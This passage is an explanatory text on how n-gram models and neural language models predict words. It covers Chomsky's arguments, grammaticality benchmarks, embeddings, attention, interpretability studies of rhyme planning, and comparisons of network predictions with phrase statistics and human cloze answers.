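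The students then judged whether new sequences resembled the ones they had typed. They accepted 72 percent of grammatical sequences with one new pair and 59 percent of those in which all three pairs were new. The latter are the equivalent of Chomsky's sentence. They accepted only 28 to 29 percent of ungrammatical sequences. Bigram counts cannot explain this result, but memory for position might, because each letter always appeared in the same place in the sequence.

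A second experiment makes position a less likely explanation. The researchers trained a small recurrent network on 500 sentences of two to five words from a similar language with 36 words. They gave the network no information about which words were nouns or verbs. Its average error was 0.75 on a grammatical sentence whose word pairs were all new, 0.82 when two words in that sentence were swapped, and 0.95 when the whole order was reversed. The error on the new grammatical sentence did not differ significantly from the error on the training sentences. An n-gram model without smoothing gives all three test sentences a probability of zero.

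The language was tiny and very regular, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people learn English. But it shows that a system can learn from word sequences alone to prefer a grammatical sentence whose word pairs were not in its training data.

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, calls the claim of equal remoteness "clearly false" but thinks that the rebuttals miss its purpose. Chomsky explained in 1969 that he was targeting a theory of learning in which a language can contain only the sentences that a person has already heard. On this reading, his point was that a learner needs some principle of induction to get from observed cases to new ones, and that frequencies alone do not supply one.

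The claim is true on this reading, and Pereira's model is not a counterexample, because its word classes are a principle of this kind. But the 1956 paper goes further and concludes that statistical approximation "appears to be irrelevant to grammar", which the experiments contradict.

### Why the two sentences have to match

Chomsky's prediction about the ranked list has held up better. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why, by treating a sentence as the result of choosing a message and then putting it into words, with or without a grammatical error:

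P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string, m is the message, and g indicates whether the wording is grammatical. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. The last factor, P(m), can outweigh the others. People write about one moon far more often than about several, and GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Similarly, "He went to the store herself" could well get a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

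Hu and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, on English sentences. In pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers compared every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, none of five scoring formulas put the grammatical sentence first more than 75 percent of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency.

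So even a large neural network's ranked list mixes grammatical and ungrammatical strings, as Chomsky expected. But he also said that a string's rank has no significant correlation with its grammaticality, and 75 percent is well above the 50 percent expected by chance.

According to Hu and colleagues, any model that has learned what people tend to write about should assign overlapping probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A fair test therefore has to compare sentences that carry the same message and differ only in grammar. Some critics instead take the overlap as evidence that language models cannot represent grammar.

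### Agreement across intervening words

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" differ only in the verb. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular and so favours the incorrect "is".

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the standard collection of minimal pairs for English, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas of grammar. A program produced the sentences by filling templates written by linguists with words from a list of more than 3,000. Some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

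| | Words or tokens of training text | All pairs | Subject–verb agreement | Reflexives (themselves/herself) | Islands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-gram model | 3.1 billion | 61.2% | 60.3% | 47.9% | 57.2% |
| Recurrent network | 83 million | 69.8% | 80.1% | 91.7% | 46.6% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | 69.6% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 81.5% | 89.0% | 99.6% | 70.6% |
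| Individual people | – | 88.6% | 90.9% | 97.5% | 84.9% |

Islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is grammatical, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not.

The 5-gram model had the lowest overall score, although it was trained on about 37 times as much text as the recurrent network. Its short window cannot be the only reason, because many of the test sentences fit inside it. In "Many girls insulted themselves", "girls" is only two places before "themselves", yet the model did no better than chance on such sentences, probably because "many girls insulted" is so rare. Without an example of that phrase, the model has to fall back on "insulted" alone, which gives no clue to whether "themselves" or "herself" should follow.

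Warstadt and colleagues also tested sentences in which other words separate the two that must agree. Adding an adjective, as in "Ron saw that nice man" instead of "Ron saw that man", lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 percentage points on average, while the neural networks lost only 3 to 5 points. The phrase "that nice man" fits within the five words the 5-gram model considers, so sparsity must be the problem here too.

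They then put a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb:

- The sisters bake.
- The sisters of Cheryl bake.
- The sisters who met Cheryl bake.

The extra noun consistently misled the 5-gram model. It also lowered accuracy by 22 points for GPT-2 and 20 for the recurrent network, but by only 5 for Transformer-XL. All three networks stayed above chance.

In all of these examples, "sisters" is within four words of the verb. Chomsky's second argument proves that, for any given n-gram model, some sentences are too long. In practice, such models fail on much shorter sentences, because their training text contains too few examples of even the word sequences that fit within the window.

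### Agreement in newer networks

Some of the 2019 conclusions about neural networks are now out of date. Warstadt and colleagues found almost no difference between four sizes of GPT-2 and thought that larger models were unlikely to do better. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that includes BLiMP scores from 25 papers, finds that transformers generally score higher when they are larger or trained on more text.

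Warstadt and colleagues also estimated that their two smaller networks, at their slow rate of improvement, would need more than 10²⁰ tokens of text to match people on the hardest areas. Their table gives reason to doubt such projections. Transformer-XL gained about 0.4 percentage points on islands each time its training text doubled. At that rate, it would have scored about 51 percent with as much text as GPT-2, which scored 70.6 percent.

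Subject–verb agreement is now nearly solved for neural networks in many languages. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes it only as a control because current models already handle it well. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports that in Icelandic, Armenian, Greek, Slovak, Urdu, Dutch and Danish, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama chose the grammatical sentence in 91 to 100 percent of agreement pairs. It scored 84 to 98 percent on polarity items, words like "ever" that usually need a negative ("The truck has ever tipped over" is wrong). These tests require access to a model's probabilities, so most published scores are for open models, which are not the most capable ones.

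High scores on minimal pairs don't convince some critics, because ungrammatical sentences are also rare and a model might be responding only to rarity. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for grammaticality inside the networks instead. They studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, all of which scored above chance on BLiMP. A network produces a list of numbers for each token it processes. Li and Kim averaged the lists for the final punctuation mark, separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then classified each new sentence by where its list fell along the line between the two averages.

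The researchers calculated the averages from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested the method on BLiMP. They counted it as successful on a set of sentences if it beat a control with scrambled labels by at least 5 percentage points, which is a low bar. The method met this standard on 94 percent of the BLiMP sets for the largest model, Qwen3-14B, but on only 13 percent for the smallest.

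To check whether they had only found a measure of probability, Li and Kim recalculated the averages from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. If the line had tracked probability, it should have reversed direction, but accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. These networks learned only to predict text, yet they distinguish grammatical sentences from merely probable ones, as Chomsky said a description of English must. The separation is imperfect because the method also picked up some differences in plausibility and other sentence properties.

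The second argument also applies in principle to transformers, since they too have a maximum context. But their contexts run to thousands of tokens, and people hardly ever write sentences that long. Transformers also make better use of the words inside the window. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of seven large language models, finds that a network uses some of the same internal units for different kinds of agreement. A phrase table has no such shared parts, so its count for "sisters bake" doesn't affect its prediction after "the cooks".

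## How does a neural network predict a phrase it has never seen?

An n-gram table treats "haddock" and "fish" as unrelated words. A neural network represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training gives similar lists to words used in similar ways. What the network learns about "fish" therefore also changes its predictions after "haddock". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton demonstrated the idea in the mid-1980s with a very small network that learned the relationships within two families.

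### Two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, invented an English family and an Italian family of twelve people each, with family trees of the same shape, so that Colin has the same place in the English tree as Alfonso has in the Italian one. A neural network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin has-aunt", and had to name whoever completed the fact, here Margaret and Jennifer. This task is a small version of next-word prediction, with two words of context.

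The two trees contain 104 such facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and kept four back as a test.

The network consists of layers of units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In the input layer, each of the 24 people and 12 relationships has its own unit, so at this stage any two people are equally different, as they would be in a table. The people's units feed into a group of six units, whose activity is the person's embedding. Another six units do the same for relationships. A layer of 12 units combines the two embeddings, and another layer of six leads to 24 output units, one for each person.

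The weights start out small and random. In training, the program compares the network's output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce that error. This procedure is called back-propagation, and Hinton repeated it for 1,500 passes through the 100 facts.

Afterwards he looked at what the six units for people represented. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked a person's generation, with a middling value for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The input didn't label these features, but the network learned them because they made the facts easier to predict. No unit represented a person's sex, probably because words like "aunt" already settle the sex of the answer.

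The network can use features like these to work out a missing fact. Suppose "Colin has-aunt" was one of the four missing facts. Colin's embedding marks him as English and in the youngest generation, and the answer to "has-aunt" must be a woman one generation up. That leaves three women, one of whom is his mother. The network can learn to rule out mothers by training on the other facts about aunts, including those about Alfonso's aunts, because the two families share most of their features.

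A trigram table would have no count for "Colin has-aunt" and would fall back on the most common aunts. Hinton pointed out that any method based on direct correlations between input and output would do badly here. During training, the person in a test question had appeared only with other answers, so the correlation would make the right answer seem less likely.

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights. It got all four test facts right the first time and three the second. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account in *Nature*, mentions only the perfect score. Eight answers about two perfectly regular families are weak evidence of how well the method generalises. *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton) later reported a method that did better on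 this kind of task. The experiment matters more as a demonstration that a network can find useful features by itself.

### Embeddings for a whole vocabulary

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, applied the idea to ordinary text, with vocabularies of about 17,000 words and embeddings of 30 to 100 numbers. Their network predicts the next word in four steps:

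1. It looks up the embeddings of the previous n−1 words and joins them into one long list, x.
2. A hidden layer computes several weighted sums of the numbers in x and squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1.
3. From the hidden layer, the network computes a score for every word in the vocabulary.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In symbols, with y for the list of scores,

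y = b + U tanh(d + Hx)

P(w | context) = exp(y_w) / Σ exp(yᵢ)

H and U are tables of weights, b and d are lists of constants, and tanh is the squeezing function. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Some versions also connect the embeddings directly to the scores. Training adjusts the embeddings along with all the other numbers, so each word's embedding comes to hold values that help predict the words after it. The researchers also tried fixed embeddings, calculated beforehand from counts of which words occur near each other, but these did not work well.

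"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" uses the example sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom". If "cat" has an embedding close to that of "dog", and "bedroom" one close to that of "room", training on this sentence also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", because small changes in the network's input cause only small changes in its output. Six of the seven words have a close substitute in the second sentence, so one training sentence supports 2⁶, or 64, variants, including itself. Word classes also let similar words share evidence, but an embedding can place a word near one group in some respects and near another group in others.

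The network is also compact. The version for Associated Press news predicted each word from the previous five and had about 12 million adjustable numbers. A table of every possible six-word sequence over the same vocabulary would have about 3 × 10²⁵ entries.

Bengio and colleagues compared the network with the best n-gram models of the time, including Kneser–Ney smoothing and models with word classes. On the Brown corpus, a collection of mixed American writing, they trained on 800,000 words and measured perplexity on another 181,000:

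| Model | Words of context | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kneser–Ney | 2 | 323 |
| Kneser–Ney | 4 | 321 |
| Best word-class model | 2 | 312 |
| Best word-class model | 4 | 312 |
| Network alone | 2 | 293 |
| Network alone | 4 | 268 |
| Network averaged with a trigram model | 4 | 252 |

Two extra words of context hardly helped the n-gram models, which had too few examples to use them, but they clearly helped the network.

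The paper's main claim, a difference of about 24 percent, is based on a perplexity of 312 for the best n-gram model and 252 for a neural network averaged with a count-based model. The network alone had a perplexity 14 percent below the n-gram model's. Averaging always helped, which suggests that the two kinds of model make mistakes on different words.

With 14 million words of Associated Press news, the gap was smaller, with a perplexity of 109 for the averaged model and 117 for a Kneser–Ney 5-gram model. The paper gives no figure for the network alone. Training was also slow, taking three weeks on 40 processors for five passes through the news text, whereas training an n-gram model only requires counting word sequences.

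### Haddock beside fish

The four-sentence corpus about fish and chips shows how an embedding solves the problem of "haddock and". Hinton used the example of "fish and chips" in a talk to explain how autocomplete worked when it relied on counts, as reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024).

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each word has an embedding of two numbers, the first high for food from the sea and the second high for baked food. "Fish" is (0.9, 0.1) and "bread" is (0.1, 0.9). (In a real embedding, single numbers seldom have such a clear meaning.)

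The network now meets a fifth sentence, "they sold haddock", and needs an embedding for the new word. For a variant of their design, Bengio and colleagues suggested averaging the embeddings of the words the network had expected in that place, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gave "fish" a probability of 0.9 after "they sold" and "bread" 0.1, then "haddock" starts at

0.9 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.82, 0.18)

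This is very close to "fish", although the two words have never appeared in the same sentence.

Next comes the prediction. Suppose the last word is "and", the word before it has the embedding (a, b), and training on the original four sentences has produced these scores for three possible next words:

- chips: 4a
- rice: 3a
- butter: 4b

After "fish and", the scores are 3.6, 2.7 and 0.4. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

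| Context | chips | rice | butter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fish and | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| haddock and | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| bread and | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The network's calculation makes "chips" likely after both "fish and" and "haddock and" because the input numbers are nearly the same for the two phrases. The trigram model had to treat "rice" and "butter" alike after "haddock and", but the network gives "rice" a much higher probability because "rice" has followed "fish and" in the training text.

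The example leaves out the hidden layer, which a network needs for real text. "Chips" is a good prediction after "fish and" but a poor one after "fish is" or "salt and". Adding up separate contributions from each word is not enough to capture this, but a hidden unit can respond to the combination of a word for a fish followed by "and".

Embeddings can also lead to wrong predictions. If the fifth sentence had been "they sold pencils", the same averaging would have placed "pencils" beside "fish", and the network would have predicted "chips" after "pencils and". Only more text about pencils would correct the embedding, so rare words remain harder to predict.

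### How attention connects distant words

Bengio's network still has a fixed window of a few words, with separate weights for each position. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. It combines words through a mechanism called attention, which can draw on any earlier position in the context.

Every position in the text has its own list of numbers, which starts as the embedding of its token along with information about where the token stands. To update the list at one position, the network does the following:

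1. It computes a "query" from the list at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the list at every position up to and including the current one. These are shorter lists, and learned weights determine how to compute them.
2. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A good match gives a high score.
3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1.
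4. The network averages the values according to these weights and adds the result to the list at the current position.

Each layer of a transformer does this many times with different learned weights, and each copy is called an attention head. A small network like Bengio's hidden layer then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats these steps on the updated lists. After the last layer, the list at the final position gives the scores for the next token.

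Take "The cooks who fried the fish and chips", after which a 5-gram model could not choose between "is" and "are". Suppose an attention head has learned to look for the subject of the sentence. With invented scores of 5 for "cooks", 1 each for "fish" and "chips", and 0 for the other five words, "cooks" receives an attention weight of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 2e + 5) = 0.93

The value from "cooks" therefore dominates the average and can carry the information that the subject is plural. If another twenty words with scores of 0 come before the verb, the attention weight on "cooks" falls only to 0.83. Attention compares positions in pairs, so an unfamiliar word between the subject and the verb doesn't break the connection, although it would in a model that looks for the longest match. The network also uses the same learned weights to compute queries and keys at every position, so training examples with a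 short gap help it with longer ones.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced a case of this in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and had them write the second. A model had generated the first lines, to avoid couplets that Qwen-3 might have memorised. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter version continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

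To see how the model found the rhyme, the researchers used transcoders, which are extra networks that imitate parts of the model using units that are mostly switched off. Each active unit, or feature, tends to correspond to something a person can recognise. Halfway through the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, where they raised the probability of "laid". The model did not need a stored phrase linking "stayed" to "laid" across the words between them.

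### Is a transformer an n-gram model with a very large n?

A transformer has a maximum context length. If the maximum is 1,000 tokens, each prediction depends on at most the previous 1,000 tokens. This is the Markov assumption with n = 1,001, so a transformer appears to be just an n-gram model of very high order.

This is mathematically correct. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, define an n-gram model by the Markov assumption alone, without mentioning counts. They also cite a proof of the converse, that for any n-gram model, some transformer can reproduce it. But the definition only limits which tokens can affect a prediction. It doesn't specify where the probabilities come from, and for a context of this length they can't come from a table.

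A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ contexts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A table would need a row for each. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens could fill at most 5 trillion rows, about 10¹³, so the row for almost any new context would be empty.

A large language model has billions of parameters, which is also negligible compared with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. It can't store an independent set of probabilities for each context, so it uses the same parameters for all of them. When training changes a parameter to improve the prediction after one context, the predictions after many other contexts change too. This sharing allows a network to generalise. It also limits the network to a minute fraction of all possible tables, mainly those in which similar contexts have similar continuations.

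Bengio's results show the effect of sharing when n is small enough for a table to be practical. With two words of context, his network is a trigram model by this definition. Its perplexity on the Brown corpus was 293, against 323 for Kneser–Ney smoothing with the same two words and training text, so the difference must come from how each model gets its probabilities.

### When counting does better

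Sharing parameters helps only if similar contexts have similar continuations. Svete and colleagues tested this with artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. They generated random n-gram models of two main kinds. In the first, the probabilities after each context were arbitrary, so knowing the continuations of one context did not help predict those of any other. In the second, the probabilities depended on shared features of the symbols, much as "fish" and "haddock" share features.

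The researchers sampled 50,000 training strings from each artificial language. They then trained transformers, a Bengio-style network and several count-based models with different kinds of smoothing. The measure was the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the learned ones, which is 0 for a perfect match. The table gives the result of the best model of each type:

| n | Symbols | Possible contexts | Probabilities | Counting | Transformer | Bengio-style network |
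| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 | 32,768 | arbitrary | 3.04 | 67.06 | 60.87 |
| 6 | 16 | about 1 million | arbitrary | 50.35 | 86.38 | 90.01 |
| 6 | 8 | 32,768 | shared features | 2.36 | 4.63 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 16 | about 1 million | shared features | 3.11 | 3.68 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 × 10¹² | shared features | 25.72 | 9.52 | 5.96 |
| 12 | 256 | 3 × 10²⁶ | shared features | 89.90 | 33.99 | 11.20 |

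Counting predicted much better than the networks when the probabilities were arbitrary. With 32,768 contexts, it had enough examples of most of them, and the networks treated similar contexts alike, which only made their predictions worse. With a million contexts, the same amount of text provided far fewer examples of each, and counting did badly too, though still better than the networks.

When the probabilities depended on shared features, the result varied with the number of contexts. According to the paper's summary, transformers beat counting on these languages, but counting was slightly better at n = 4 and n = 6. Transformers were far better at n = 8 and n = 12, where a table of counts would be mostly empty.

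The Bengio-style network did best on all the languages with shared features. It had the advantage of a window of exactly the right length, whereas a transformer has to learn which earlier symbols matter. The transformer's softmax attention also never gives an irrelevant symbol a weight of exactly zero. Transformers did somewhat better with modified attention that can give zero weights.

Real text contains both kinds of regularity. The digits of a phone number are nearly arbitrary, so the best way to predict them is to memorize them. The words that follow the name of a fish depend mostly on features it shares with other fish. The experiment cannot show how much of the regularity in ordinary language is of each kind, because its languages have at most 256 symbols and no meaning.

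### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for parts of the model, and for each prompt they drew a graph of which features had activated which others. Because the graph describes this stand-in and not the model itself, they checked it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and observing how its output changed.

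One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step that recalling a memorised sentence would not require. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model answered with the capitals of other states.

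The swap is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not lead to Sacramento. But Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut that bypasses Texas. Both routes contribute to the answer in parallel.

Another test concerned the order in which the model settles on words. It received this first line of a couplet:

He saw a carrot and had to grab it,

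and continued:

His hunger was like a starving rabbit

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated rhyme features there, which in turn activated the two candidates. The researchers had expected the model to reach the last few words before selecting a word that made sense and rhymed.

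The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In another test on 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. A first line about moonlight, for example, led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Changing the same features at other positions in the carrot couplet had no effect.

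A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. How often it does so is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model did not always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the features. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes.

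### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Later studies looked for the same behaviour in open models and mostly did not find it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. As a model wrote the second line of a couplet, they replaced its internal values at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model had stored its plan there, the swap should change the rhyme.

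In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, replacing the numbers at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, depending on the layer. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break, and three of them put at least 0.95 of their attention weight on the last word of the first line. In every other model tested, replacing the numbers at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing those at the rhyme word changed the rhyme. These models attended to the rhyme word while writing, as Qwen-3 did with "stayed".

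Ma and Rui could also use a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from the numbers computed at the line break in the largest models of all three families. Most of the models evidently had this information but did not use it, so finding a word's features inside a network is not enough to show that the network is planning.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller Google model, also seems to plan. One of its features responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after the first line, but not to the line break after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break. Size alone does not explain which models plan, since Llama models with 70 billion parameters did not plan in Ma and Rui's tests.

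Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all of a model's internal values at that point changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but doesn't refute it, because his models were far smaller.

Planning over a shorter distance appears to be more common. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

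In that model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Suppressing them made "an" less likely. When the model had got the article wrong, strengthening such features made the right one more likely. Qwen-3 also has features for the coming number in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on a number it has not yet written. The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would involve no planning, but "is 1" is much harder to regard as one word.

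## How closely do large language models follow phrase statistics?

A network that writes "an" because "accountant" will follow does something that a phrase table cannot do. But most words in ordinary text don't require looking ahead like this. After "fish and", a large language model and a trigram table will both predict "chips". Several researchers have compared the two kinds of prediction word by word to find out how much phrase counts can explain of a network's behaviour.

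### What 98 percent of the variance means

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They tested 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. The networks had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and used either the transformer design or one of two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to the actual next word in about 78,000 places, using sentences that were not in the training text.

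They then tried to reproduce those probabilities from three simple numbers. The first was how common the word is, and the second was its 5-gram probability, which they calculated with stupid backoff from infini-gram's counts. The third was how similar the word's embedding is to the average embedding of the words around it. The formula is a weighted sum:

log P_network(w) ≈ a + b₁ log P₁(w) + b₂ log P₅(w | previous four words) + b₃ × similarity

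The constant a and the three weights come from fitting the formula to each checkpoint separately. At best, the formula explained 98 percent of the variance in the network's log probabilities.

"Variance explained" compares the formula's errors with the spread of the values it has to reproduce. Suppose a network gives four words probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their base-10 logarithms are −1, −2, −4 and −5, which average −3. The squared distances from that average add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. If the formula gives −1.5, −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5, each error is 0.5 and the squared errors add up to 1. This leaves 1/10 of the variance unexplained, so the formula explains 90 percent.

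The formula explains a high percentage of the variance, but an error of 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm still means that each probability is wrong by a factor of about three. If the formula explained only 50 percent of the variance in this example, the typical error would be a factor of 13. The percentage can be high despite such errors because word probabilities vary enormously, and a formula can explain most of that variance by getting the difference between common words like "the" and rare words like "haddock" roughly right.

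The 98 percent figure is also a peak from early in training. Each network's fit peaked at between 86 and 98 percent, when word frequency had its strongest influence and the weight on the 5-gram probability was close to zero or slightly negative. At that point, the networks had learned little more than which words are common. The fit then dropped sharply and levelled off, staying at 50 percent or more even for the largest networks.

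During training, the networks' predictions correlated most strongly first with single-word frequencies, then with bigram probabilities, then with trigrams, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest that Michaelov and colleagues tested. All three designs followed this sequence. Networks of different sizes ended up about equally close to the 5-gram probabilities, but the larger ones moved further from the short n-grams. The smaller ones may lack the capacity to replace these crude statistics with anything better.

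Even late in training, the networks still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would suggest.

### Choosing the rule after the prediction

In an earlier study, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often at least one rule based on phrase counts gives the same top prediction as a transformer. He trained transformers on Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and compared them with a set of rules that use up to seven tokens of context. Each rule keeps some of these tokens, drops others, and replaces others with a wildcard that matches any token. It then looks up what followed the resulting pattern in the training text.

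The four-sentence corpus shows how such rules can disagree. Take the new context "they sold bread and":

- Keeping only "bread and" predicts "butter", from "they ate bread and butter".
- Keeping "sold" and "and", with a wildcard between them, predicts "chips", from "they sold fish and chips".

For every token, Nguyen calculated the predictions of all the rules (up to 378) and selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's. If a network predicted "butter" here, he would select the first rule, and if it predicted "chips", the second, so either prediction would count in the rules' favor.

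With this method, the selected rule had the same top prediction as the network for 79 percent of tokens on TinyStories and 68 percent on Wikipedia. The table compares this with simpler sets of rules:

| Rule | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token only | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest match, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best match of any length up to seven, chosen afterwards | 65.2% | 52.7% |
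| Best of all the rules, chosen afterwards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the first two rows describe models that could predict text by themselves. The third row uses the same phrase counts as the second. The only difference is that Nguyen chose the match length after seeing the network's prediction, which adds almost nine percentage points on both collections. Wildcards and dropped tokens add about 14 more, but nobody knows how much of that gain would remain if a program had to select the rule in advance.

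Nguyen acknowledges this limit and calls the result a description rather than an explanation, which would have to predict which rule fits which context. He also points out that a large enough set of rules could match any top prediction trivially, for example with one rule for each word in the vocabulary. To guard against this, he measured how far each rule's full set of probabilities was from the model's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On TinyStories the average distance was 0.27 for the best rule and 0.47 for the longest match, so the richer rules fit better. But a distance of 0.27 still means about a quarter of the probability is on different words.

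The phrase rules fitted some contexts much better than others. Nguyen trained five copies of a network on the same stories in different orders. When the copies made similar predictions for a context, at least one rule usually came close to them, even if the context was rare in the training text. The rules often fitted badly when the copies disagreed.

As in Michaelov and colleagues' results, the networks' predictions moved away from the simpler rules during training. They eventually became less like those of any rule with four or fewer tokens of context, but kept getting closer to those of rules with six or seven.

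### Bees and wasps

Both studies compare networks with counts, but networks can also be compared with people. In a cloze test, people read the beginning of a sentence and write the word they expect next. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared human answers to 3,085 sentence beginnings, each completed by at least 100 people, with the predictions of two kinds of model. One was Pythia, a family of open transformers of different sizes trained on the same text, and the other was a 5-gram model based on Wikipedia.

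For the sentence beginning "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". A 5-gram model uses only "and feared encountering a" here, so "bees" is outside its context. The top predictions from the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia were "swarm" and "bee", followed by "new", which is common after "a" but unrelated to bees. The 2.8-billion-parameter version's top five included "colony" and what were probably the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp".

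Across all the sentences, the rank correlation between Pythia's predictions and the 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 for the version with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.) The correlation between human answers and the 5-gram scores was only 0.18. The larger models' predictions were also closer to the human answers in this test.

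The gap between 0.44 and 0.18 is only a rough measure of how much more Pythia depends on phrases than people do. A hundred answers are too few to distinguish a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one with 1 in a million, which lowers any correlation with the human data. Pythia's probabilities were also poor estimates of the human ones. It typically gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three out of four people wrote.

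Readers spend less time on predictable words, and eye trackers can measure this. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) found that the networks whose probabilities correlate most with n-gram probabilities are also the best at predicting reading times. Networks that are very good at predicting the next word predict reading times less well. So a model that follows phrase statistics may not be processing language in an unhumanlike way. People seem to rely on these statistics as they read, but much less when they stop to think of a word.

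### Bigrams inside the network

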